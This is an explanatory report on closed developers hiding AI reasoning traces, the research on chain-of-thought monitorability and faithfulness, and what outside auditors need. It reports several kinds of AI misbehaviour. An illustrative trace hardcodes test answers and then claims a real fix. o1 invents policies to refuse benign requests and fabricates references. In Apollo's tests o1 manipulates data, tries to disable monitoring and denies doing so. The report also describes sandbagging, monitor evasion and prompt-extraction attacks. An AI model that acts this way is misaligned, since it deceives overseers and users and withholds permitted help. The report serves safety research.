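# Limited access to the reasoning traces of closed AI models

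## Reasoning traces and what an audit of them requires

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before its final answer. The leading systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work this way. The unedited text of these steps is called the raw reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its user, cheating on a task or aware that someone is testing it.

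Outsiders can seldom do the same. The leading models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's product or programming interface (API). Developers mostly withhold the raw reasoning text, partly for fear of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Customers usually get a reasoning summary instead, which is a shortened and possibly filtered account, usually written by another model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and read everything it writes. OpenAI has both kinds of model. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that its open-weight model returns the raw trace with the answer by default, and that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now.

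### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of calculation through its network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation, but the model can spread a long problem over many passes by writing intermediate results in a reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives the length of a trace as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Models learn to write traces through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers, including the kinds of trace that helped.

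Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a function that calculates shipping costs and fails its three tests.

| Part of the run | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | "The tests use parcels of 2, 5 and 9 kilos and expect 4.10, 7.60 and 12.30. The tariff file is missing, so I can't work out the rule. But the tests only use these three weights. If I return the three prices directly, everything passes. Other weights will come out wrong. No test covers them. Do that." |
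| Reasoning summary | "I compared the function with the prices that the tests expect and changed it to return them." |
| Final answer | "I have repaired the shipping-cost function. All three tests now pass." (The new code follows.) |
| Token count | 174 output tokens, of which 88 are reasoning tokens |

OpenAI's API gives customers the answer and the token count, and a summary of the reasoning only on request. It never gives them the reasoning trace, although OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. In the sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can't see 86% of the output they pay for.

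The invented summary contains nothing false, and a programmer who read the new code carefully would find the three fixed prices without the trace. But only the trace shows that the model noticed the fault and went ahead because no test would expose it, which distinguishes a deliberate shortcut from a misreading of the task. Sometimes the output contains no clue at all. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and the concern is the model's reason for giving them.

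A company with access to reasoning traces can also count how often its models reason deceptively, which nobody could do from answers alone. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5, as cited by the American think tank AEI, an automated monitor found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and caught 84% of all actual cases.

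### How much the trace adds

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect important properties of a model's behaviour. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) attempts to measure monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations fall into three types.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to the question. They compare runs with and without the change and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour shifted. Process evaluations use tasks with few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property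 evaluation, the monitor tries to predict a feature of the output that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

OpenAI tested monitors that had access to only the trace, only the actions and final outputs, or all of these. In almost every setting, monitors with the trace did substantially better than monitors with only actions and outputs. When the monitored model was o4-mini, letting the monitors reason for longer improved their performance more if they had the trace.

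Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length before answering. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could come close to the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept extra computation or slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them sat well off the trend.

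Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise that a model is bending its answer to please the user. Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability materially, but that finding rests on two training runs. These results cover only models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, and in September 2026 OpenAI warned that its newer GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Researchers from several rival laboratories had already called the opportunity to monitor reasoning traces fragile in a joint 2025 position paper.

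OpenAI also wanted to compare its models with those of other developers. Like any outsider, it had to pick models that give access to the full trace, and it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI says it has since begun to release datasets and reference code from the work, though the code is of little use on a model whose trace stays hidden. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of the evaluations to 12 models.

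### Hidden traces and unfaithful ones

A reasoning trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what led the model to its answer. A company may withhold its model's traces, and even a trace that anyone can read may be unfaithful. Access does not make traces more faithful, but without it outsiders cannot find out how unfaithful a model's traces are.

Researchers often assume that reasoning traces are faithful. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built on chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on its answer immediately and then write a justification. It may need the extra forward passes that a long trace provides, while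 the text of the trace does not correspond to the computation being performed. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choice or word order, where an ordinary reader would not see it.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion and a supposed leak of the answer key. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and that traces omitting the hint tended to be longer than those acknowledging it. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates should not be taken to represent current models.

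Later work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has changed how much can be concluded from these figures. METR repeated a version of the experiment and objected that the hints were too easy, because a model can take in "the answer is A" within a single forward pass and doesn't need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) added 131 clues, some of which took several steps to decipher, to mathematical problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer then meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

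That standard is looser than Anthropic's. When METR counted only explicit mentions, the models were unreliable even with hard clues. But a detector that had only the problem, the trace and the output recognised clue use 99.3% of the time, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of runs without a clue. A trace can therefore be good evidence even if it is not a true account. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues at all, which may have made their traces more revealing. However, the results held up under modest attempts to make the models conceal their reasoning.

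Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly, and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to the wording, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge can change the result substantially. On the same 10,276 influenced answers, one automated judge classed 69.7% as faithful and another procedure classed 82.6% as faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A published faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the traces and the judge's instructions.

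Young also ran a keyword search, cruder than the main analysis, that found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so someone who could read only that model's answers would have concluded that it never acknowledges using a hint.

METR's result suggested that traces become reliable once a model needs them to reach its answer. Bürger and colleagues dispute this in its general form. They gave small open-weight models hard classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records, and removed one item of information at a time. Let p₁ be the share of runs that reach the correct diagnosis with the item present, and p₀ the share without it. Then at least

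R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers with the item present owe something to it. If the item raises the rate from 40% to 50%, R is one fifth. A monitorable model should mention the item's influence in at least that share of the traces behind its correct answers. With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 19% and 24% of correct diagnoses respectively, in cases where the model had a less than 1% chance of getting there without written reasoning. The traces almost never mentioned the influence of either.

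The two findings are compatible. Models had to work out METR's clues, and they did that work in the trace, whereas a patient's sex can shift a diagnosis slightly at many points without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when the process of interest takes up enough consecutive passes by itself. This is still a hypothesis, and they tested only benign tasks on models with at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, traces should be more useful for detecting planned sabotage than subtle bias, and a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that bias played no part.

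### Six requirements

The researchers could run these experiments because they controlled nearly everything about them. An outside auditor of a closed model would need much the same control. The unit of such an audit is the transcript, which records the model's instructions in a single run, its actions, the results its tools returned and, if the company includes it, the raw trace.

1. Raw text. Davies and Bearman point out that a third party cannot reproduce a developer's scores for legibility, faithfulness or detection without the traces. They recommend API access to unsummarised traces for qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and governments. A summary like the one in the shipping example would hide the very thing the auditor is looking for.

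2. A known rule for choosing transcripts. From a random sample, drawn by chance, an auditor can estimate how often something happens in the whole. A selected sample, which a search or a person has picked, can prove that a behaviour occurs but gives no direct estimate of how often. Fifty transcripts that turned up in a search for the word "cheat" could come from a model that cheats constantly or from one that hardly ever does. The auditor also has to know the completeness of the set, that is, what share of the relevant activity it contains.

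3. Enough transcripts. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find, as METR's three cases in 21,272 illustrate. Small influences take many runs to measure: Bürger and colleagues drew batches of 1,000 traces for each question and condition, up to two batches apiece, and even so could draw conclusions only about the whole set of traces and never about a single one.

4. The ability to query the model again. R cannot be calculated from a fixed archive, because it takes runs with and without the item in question. Other tests go further and alter the trace itself. To look for hidden codes, researchers reword it and see whether the model's performance drops. OpenAI's ordinary customers can carry a trace over to a later request, in encrypted form if need be, but they cannot read or rewrite it. OpenAI also found, in preliminary work, that follow-up questions such as whether the model had used a hint made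 it easier to monitor, and that the traces written in response gave away more than the replies did.

5. Knowledge of how the developer trained the model. If training penalised suspicious content in the trace, the model may have learned to leave such content out and carry on with the behaviour, so that a clean trace could mean either good conduct or good concealment. Davies and Bearman ask for details of the architecture too, since some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without text. They concede that outsiders often cannot verify claims about training pressure and that developers regard their training set-ups as highly sensitive. The likeliest route to this knowledge is an embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside the company with access to internal material.

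6. Freedom to publish. Companies that grant access may reserve the right of redaction, the removal of material from a report before it appears. Some redaction is reasonable, for instance of instructions for making a weapon. But if the developer can strike out conclusions, or forbid the auditor to say that it struck anything out, a reader cannot tell an audit that found nothing from one that found something the company disliked.

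## OpenAI's o1 and the hiding of reasoning in commercial products

OpenAI began to withhold raw traces with o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in preview on 12 September 2024. Long written reasoning gave o1 a large advantage over the company's earlier models. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes o1-preview's chain of thought on several problems the company had chosen, but users would not be able to read the raw chain of thought on their own problems.

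OpenAI wrote that in deciding to hide o1's raw chain of thought it had weighed "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explained only the last of these. If the trace is faithful and legible, the company can read it to check, for example, whether the model is manipulating a user. This requires the model to write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train it to follow company policy or please users in the trace. But OpenAI also did not want to show users a trace without that training.

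OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages and offered two partial substitutes. It trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and ChatGPT displayed a summary of the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, published in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum when o3 was OpenAI's leading model, reports that developers using the API did not receive even the summary of o1's reasoning.

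The software developer Simon Willison objected on the day of the release, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). He relied on interpretability and transparency in his work, and hiding key details of how a model had handled his prompt felt to him like "a big step backwards". OpenAI suggested allowing around 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that benefit from them, so a developer whose prompt went wrong might pay for a long record of what happened without being able to read it, and still have to guess the cause. An auditor also has to guess, and a wrong guess may concern the model's safety.

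OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and o1-mini from the API and deprecated o1, so ordinary customers can no longer repeat a test on the preview models.

### The warnings to users

Some users tried to uncover the hidden reasoning as soon as the models came out, and within days OpenAI was emailing them warnings. The emails asked them to "halt this activity", as quoted in PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, and threatened to cut off their access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", the name the emails used for o1. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that the emails accused recipients of "attempting to circumvent safeguards".

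Users disagreed about what triggered a warning. One user, thebes, blamed the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt, another blamed "internal reasoning", and some thought "reasoning" alone was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning inside the chat after he told the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. His case suggests an automatic filter that matched words without accounting for their meaning. PC Gamer concluded that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context, but a few screenshots cannot establish that. Most of the coverage drew on the same posts and on reporting by Ars Technica, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to questions for Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024).

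Marco Figueroa of Mozilla had been jailbreaking the model, or writing prompts to get around its restrictions, and complained that this had put him "on the get banned list". Lodhi, in *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*, quotes his objection: "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" OpenAI could fairly answer that he had broken its terms. But the emails, as reported, made no exception for research, and Landymore points out that this makes work difficult for red-teamers, who attack models to make them safer. A researcher with an ordinary account could lose it for asking about the reasoning that an audit has to examine.

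### Monitoring and training pressure

OpenAI's monitoring argument depends on the risk that training against suspicious traces teaches a model to conceal what it is doing. In the shipping-cost example, if a grader deducted points for mentioning the shortcut, the model could avoid the deduction either by repairing the function or by keeping the fixed prices and omitting the sentence about the tests. The second option is very easy to learn and still passes the tests, so training may well reinforce it instead of the first.

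Showing traces to users gives the developer a motive to apply this pressure, though it does not apply the pressure by itself. If a visible trace is rude, confused or contrary to company policy, users will complain and post screenshots, and the obvious remedy is to train the model to write nicer traces. OpenAI removed this motive by hiding the traces. Asimov's Addendum interprets the decision the same way.

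Auditors don't give the developer the same motive to clean up traces. They have no use for a polished trace, and their reading doesn't change the model unless the developer trains on what they find. An auditor who publishes embarrassing excerpts could revive the motive, but the developer can address that more directly by promising not to train on the content of traces and letting the auditor check the training set-up. The monitoring argument is therefore a reasonable case for hiding raw traces from the general public but a poor one for hiding them from auditors. If anything, it supports giving auditors access, because a developer can still grade hidden traces during training, whether deliberately or, as OpenAI later did, by accident.

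OpenAI's launch post also leaves some doubt about how free o1's traces were from training pressure. The company reports that it built its safety policies into the chain of thought, and that the share of safe completions on its harder harmful prompts was 71.4% for GPT-4o and 93.4% for o1-preview. Later in the same post, OpenAI states that it cannot train policy compliance onto the trace, which seems to conflict with building its policies into it. Perhaps the company taught the model to recall the rules and reason about them but did not penalise traces that broke them, though that training would still have shaped what o1 wrote about policy.

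OpenAI's own monitoring found signs of this. In December 2024, OpenAI published a system card for o1, a document describing the model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). A GPT-4o model instructed to look for deception read 102,443 of o1-preview's traces and final outputs from synthetic ChatGPT prompts. It flagged 180 of them, or 0.17%. In 91 of these, about half, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. Asked for a study plan for a university application, for example, it reasoned that writing one would amount to academic "doping" and refused. In another 43 cases, the model made something up and the trace contained evidence that it knew. Asked for papers on a technical problem, it reasoned that it could not supply real references and then supplied some anyway. Someone with only the answers would have seen an unhelpful refusal in the first example and a plausible bibliography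 in the second.

Outsiders could not check the 0.17% figure. OpenAI says the monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal test set. If it had wrongly flagged even 1% of honest traces, it would have produced about a thousand false alarms, so false alarms must have been rare on this material. But we cannot tell from the 92% how much deception the monitor missed. An auditor could find out by reading a random sample of the traces that the monitor passed.

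### Readability and harmful content

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by user experience, but the excerpts in the system card give some idea. In its reasoning about references, o1 wrote, "There's no disclaim synergy with real references." OpenAI replaced parts of these excerpts with short descriptions in angle brackets, so even the published samples are incomplete.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, mostly researchers and students. Each read a trace that contained errors and tried to find the errors and their causes. Many found the text too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not trace the conclusions back to their premises once the model had begun to correct itself. Yet eight of the nine said they sometimes or often review reasoning traces. The group is tiny, but it is plausible that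 most readers would like a summary and that some want the full text as well. A developer could show the summary by default and give the trace to customers who ask for it, so user experience doesn't explain why OpenAI refuses such requests.

Harmful content is a stronger reason to hide traces. A model that is free to write anything in its trace may write out dangerous details before refusing to give them to the user. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found hazardous information in hidden reasoning even where the visible answer refused the request. It also found passwords, access keys and personal details, some of which the user had never typed in. A company has good reason not to show such text to millions of people. Showing it to a few vetted researchers is much less risky, and those who test models for dangerous capabilities may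 have to handle dangerous material anyway.

### Distillation

The remaining reason is competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the copier's model the student. A full trace gives the student every step to imitate, not just the final answer.

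*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) includes a direct comparison between training on a teacher model's full traces and training on its final answers alone. The comparison covers three small student models and two test sets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

| Student model | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
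|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The differences are very large on the easier problems. On MATH, the weakest student gained almost nothing from the traces, presumably because the material was too hard for it. However, the comparison probably exaggerates what a company gains by hiding traces. The final answer to a word problem is often a single number, and a student that learns to produce it immediately also loses the extra forward passes it could have used to work the problem out. Customers of a commercial model usually get an explained solution instead, and often a summary of the reasoning.

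Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a copier could do with that. They mainly criticize earlier work for measuring the student model immediately after distillation, when a capable rival would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either method alone.

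The reason has to do with what reinforcement learning can work on. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make that rare success normal, but it has nothing to strengthen if the chance of success is zero. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was especially good at raising the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Copied reasoning therefore only has to let the student solve harder problems occasionally, even if the copy is inexact.

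They first used an open model as the teacher so that they could compare results against its real traces. After distillation, a student trained on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and answers was weaker than one trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the harder test sets, and both students did clearly better than one that had skipped distillation. Results were similar with the closed models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the researchers had no full traces for comparison.

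Antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's output so that students learn less from it, also worked poorly as a defence. When it reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, students were worse after distillation but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. Students stayed worse only when the teacher lost 86% of its performance, which would make it impossible to sell.

All of this concerns mathematics, and the largest student that went through both kinds of training had three billion parameters. The leading closed models are far larger, and the valuable skills now include completing long programming tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to carry over but haven't shown it. If it does, a summary protects a developer's reasoning much less than it appears to in the table above, though it still makes copying take more work and helps keep passwords and similar material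 hidden.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025. DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted the charge. OpenAI was already hiding o1's traces when R1 appeared, so either hiding them did not prevent the distillation or DeepSeek built a competitive reasoning model without it.

Similar accusations returned in 2026. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic and Google, and a September advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies. According to Anthropic, attackers used many accounts in different places and sometimes had a closed model grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning, which requires no access to the closed model's reasoning. Anthropic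 also says that restrictions on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from copying Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity ability. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that made the accusations, and the copiers' training methods are unknown.

Distillation is still a reason not to sell raw traces in bulk to anyone who wants them, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor. Copying a model this way takes large quantities of text on problems the copier has chosen, and an auditor who reads a few thousand transcripts under contract has little opportunity to do it. Even a small number of traces might reveal something about how a company trains its models, since competitors could learn from the style of reasoning alone. Confidentiality terms and controlled access can address that concern without limiting the auditor to a summary.

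### What the main providers return

Not every company followed OpenAI at first. DeepSeek showed R1's entire reasoning to every user, and this was popular enough to pressure Western developers to reveal more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and Asimov's Addendum called its policy the most transparent among the companies it compared. Anthropic and Google have since switched to summaries, which Google did by changing Gemini in 2025.

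Chen and colleagues recorded what seven providers returned in March 2026. The table below uses their findings, except those on Anthropic's API, which later evidence contradicts, and adds some details from other sources.

| Provider | In the app | Through the API | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary on request; raw trace only in encrypted form | Chen and colleagues for GPT-5; OpenAI's developer guide |
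| Google | Summary | Summary; raw trace only in encrypted form | Chen and colleagues for Gemini 3; Panfilov and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary; raw trace only in encrypted form | Chen and colleagues for the app; Panfilov and colleagues, July 2026, for the API |
| xAI | Summary | No readable reasoning | Chen and colleagues for Grok 3 and 4 |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues for R1 |
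| Qwen (Alibaba) | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues for Qwen3 and 3.5 |
| Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace | Chen and colleagues for Magistral |

Chen and colleagues listed Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning, with Claude Opus 4 as the example. Panfilov and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 returned a summary and an encrypted block, and Javaheri and colleagues also describe Claude's API as returning summaries. Anthropic may have changed its policy between the two models. Chen and colleagues may instead have mistaken a summary for raw reasoning, because they counted any model-written reasoning in its own field of the response as raw, and a summary can also appear in such a field. The last four rows describe March 2026 and may not hold for newer models.

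The encrypted block, which customers can send back but not read, spares the provider from having to store the reasoning between requests.

Most companies that show their models' full reasoning traces also publish the models' parameters. They have little to gain by hiding traces in an app when anyone can download the model and read them, so their openness doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic could show traces without losing an advantage. But it weakens the argument that hiding traces improves the user experience, since R1's visible reasoning was one of its attractions.

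### What a summary can and cannot establish

OpenAI has described parts of the process by which it made summaries for o1:

1. The reasoning model writes its raw trace and then its answer.
2. A second model, the summariser, writes a shorter account of the trace. OpenAI trained it not to include content that its policies forbid.
3. ChatGPT shows this account to the user beside the answer. For o1, OpenAI produced no summary if the user had submitted an image.

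To test the summariser, OpenAI ran o1-preview on prompts that models should refuse and looked for cases where the summary contained forbidden content but the answer did not. This happened in 0.06% of completions. OpenAI also checked whether summaries improperly repeated training data and found no instances.

Both tests look for material that should not be in a summary, but neither measures what the summariser left out. If o1 works out a dangerous procedure in its trace and then refuses to give it, a summariser would fail the first test by reporting the procedure accurately and pass by leaving it out. This is sensible protection for the public, but it makes the summary least reliable where an auditor most needs it. Asimov's Addendum complained that outsiders had no tool for checking how faithfully a summary represents the trace.

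A little algebra shows how much this matters for measurement. Let q be the share of traces that contain some telling passage, such as an admission that the model used a leaked answer. Let r be the chance that the summariser keeps the passage, and f the chance that it reports one where the trace has none. The share of summaries with an admission is then

s = qr + (1 − q)f

An outsider can count s, the share of summaries that contain an admission, but doesn't know r, the share of admissions the summariser keeps, or f, the rate at which it invents them. Even if f is zero, q, the true share of traces that contain an admission, equals s divided by r. Suppose that 10% of summaries contain an admission. If the summariser keeps every such passage, the true share is 10%. If it keeps one in five, the true share is 50%. The developer can measure r by comparing summaries with their traces, and so could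 an auditor who had both.

Summaries are still useful for some purposes. They usually show which approach a model took and whether it misunderstood the question, which is often all a customer needs. Chen and colleagues built a tool that checks reasoning step by step for factual and logical errors, and they say it also works on summaries with dozens of steps, though in less detail. An auditor who reads in a summary that the model knew its references were false has good reason to ask for the trace, though the words are the summariser's and need checking.

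A summary that mentions nothing suspicious is very weak evidence that the trace contains nothing suspicious. Researchers can't use summaries to repeat the experiments on faithfulness, because when a summary doesn't mention a hint, either the reasoning model or the summariser may have left it out. They can't test for hidden codes either, because the summariser replaces the original wording. Comparisons between companies are also doubtful, because their summaries differ in style. Javaheri and colleagues found that Claude's summaries were the shortest, GPT-5 mini's were the wordiest, and Gemini's were full of personified expressions. If an auditor found more signs of misconduct in one company's summaries, the reason might only be that those summaries include more detail.

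In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and that the recovered text was more detailed than the providers' summaries.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users do not share. When it evaluated o1 in 2024, it had less than an official summary of the model's reasoning to work from. Apollo gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue the goal strongly and then let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. In 19% of runs of one data-processing task, o1 subtly manipulated the data to serve its own goal. In 5% of runs of another scenario, it tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring mechanism. Apollo designed these scenarios to bring out scheming, so the rates are weak evidence of how o1 behaves in ordinary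 use.

To learn why o1 had acted as it did, Apollo could only prompt the model for brief accounts of its own reasoning. When Apollo asked about its actions in follow-up interviews, o1 denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. o1's accounts of its actions therefore needed corroboration, and the obvious source was the reasoning trace, which Apollo did not have. Apollo recommended that developers monitor traces for scheming when models do high-stakes work such as automated AI research.

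## Academic studies that use open-weight models instead

Apollo had to work without o1's trace because it was studying o1 in particular. Academic researchers can often choose another model, and many choose one whose traces they can read. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025), a study of privacy in AI assistants, tested only open models, partly because many closed models do not expose raw traces. An assistant that books a restaurant table may have access to its user's age, address and medical history, but it should pass on only what the restaurant needs. Earlier studies had checked the answers and actions of such assistants, and *Leaky Thoughts* also checked their traces.

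### Personal data in reasoning traces

For their main test, Green and colleagues invented 20 users with 26 items of personal data each and placed them in eight situations, such as booking a medical appointment. One question about each item in each situation gave 4,160 prompts. They ran these on 13 models, including eight reasoning models, with sizes from eight billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They instructed the models to write placeholders instead of personal data in the trace, then used another language model to search the traces and answers for the real data.

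The reasoning models almost never followed the instruction to replace personal data with placeholders. Seven did so in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.4%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real item. Some of this data also reached the answers, because the models continued reasoning there in 5.55% of outputs on average. An attacker could also append an instruction to repeat any text that began like a reasoning trace, for example with "Okay,". In 24.7% of cases, this exposed at least one personal item that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not.

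These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Each prompt asked directly about one item, and the researchers read 100 leaking traces and attributed about three quarters of the leaks to the model repeating that item. An age in a hidden trace also does no harm unless someone extracts it. Still, the answers alone would have revealed little of this leakage. Panfilov and colleagues had to recover hidden text before they could find such data in the traces of closed models.

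Some of the experiments in *Leaky Thoughts* required editing the models' reasoning traces, which Green and colleagues couldn't have done with a closed model even if the provider had shown them every trace. To make a model reason for longer, they inserted words such as "But, wait," when it was about to stop. Raising the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces that used personal data rose by 12.35 points. They also stopped models at the end of the trace, replaced the personal data with placeholders and let them answer from the edited version. This improved privacy by 3.13 points on average but made the models less useful, as they shared 8.13 points less of the data that they should have shared.

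### Tests that require editing the trace

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a whole benchmark on such editing. They start the model's trace for it with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model has to meet three conditions:

- its original trace and answer support the same conclusion;
- its trace and answer after the insertion also hang together, which means that any change of mind must come with an explicit reason;
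- the insertion changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, and the failures were not obvious from the models' normal behaviour. Qwen3-32B's unedited outputs were consistent about 99% of the time, but it passed the full test only 73% of the time. An auditor who could only read its traces would have found very little to criticise.

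Han and colleagues also wanted to test closed models, but providers often check that a reasoning block is unaltered when a customer sends it back. The researchers therefore put the flawed argument into an earlier turn of a conversation and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, GPT-5.1 scored 13.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.72%. This gap is not good evidence of a difference in faithfulness, because GPT-5.1 often took the argument to be the user's and criticised it, a sensible reaction that the test is not meant to measure. Han and colleagues left both models out of their main comparison and called the problem a "fundamental limitation" in auditing proprietary systems.

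Researchers sometimes cannot even switch off a closed model's reasoning. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about the positions of objects in images, compares answers with and without written reasoning. When the researchers asked six leading models for a direct answer through their APIs, the models still produced hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the question set. At the lowest reasoning setting, the share on one set fell to 0.3% for GPT-6 Astra but only from 77.6% to 22.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon's API rejected the setting. Bürger and colleagues, like METR, needed to know what a model could do without written reasoning, and outsiders cannot reliably measure this for some of the leading closed models.

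### A study with a developer's help

Researchers who work with a developer have options besides open-weight models. Yueh-Han Chen, Robert McCarthy and colleagues from universities and OpenAI tested 13 open and closed reasoning models for *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026). They measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its trace in ways that make it harder to monitor. A model with high controllability could keep evidence of misbehavior out of its trace whenever it detected signs of monitoring.

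This is difficult to test directly because current models seem to have little reason to hide anything, so the researchers instead tested whether models follow instructions about the trace. Their test set, CoT-Control, contains 14,076 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction. A model might have to reason entirely in lower case, add a given word to every sentence, or solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in its trace. The controllability score is the share of traces in which the model follows the instruction.

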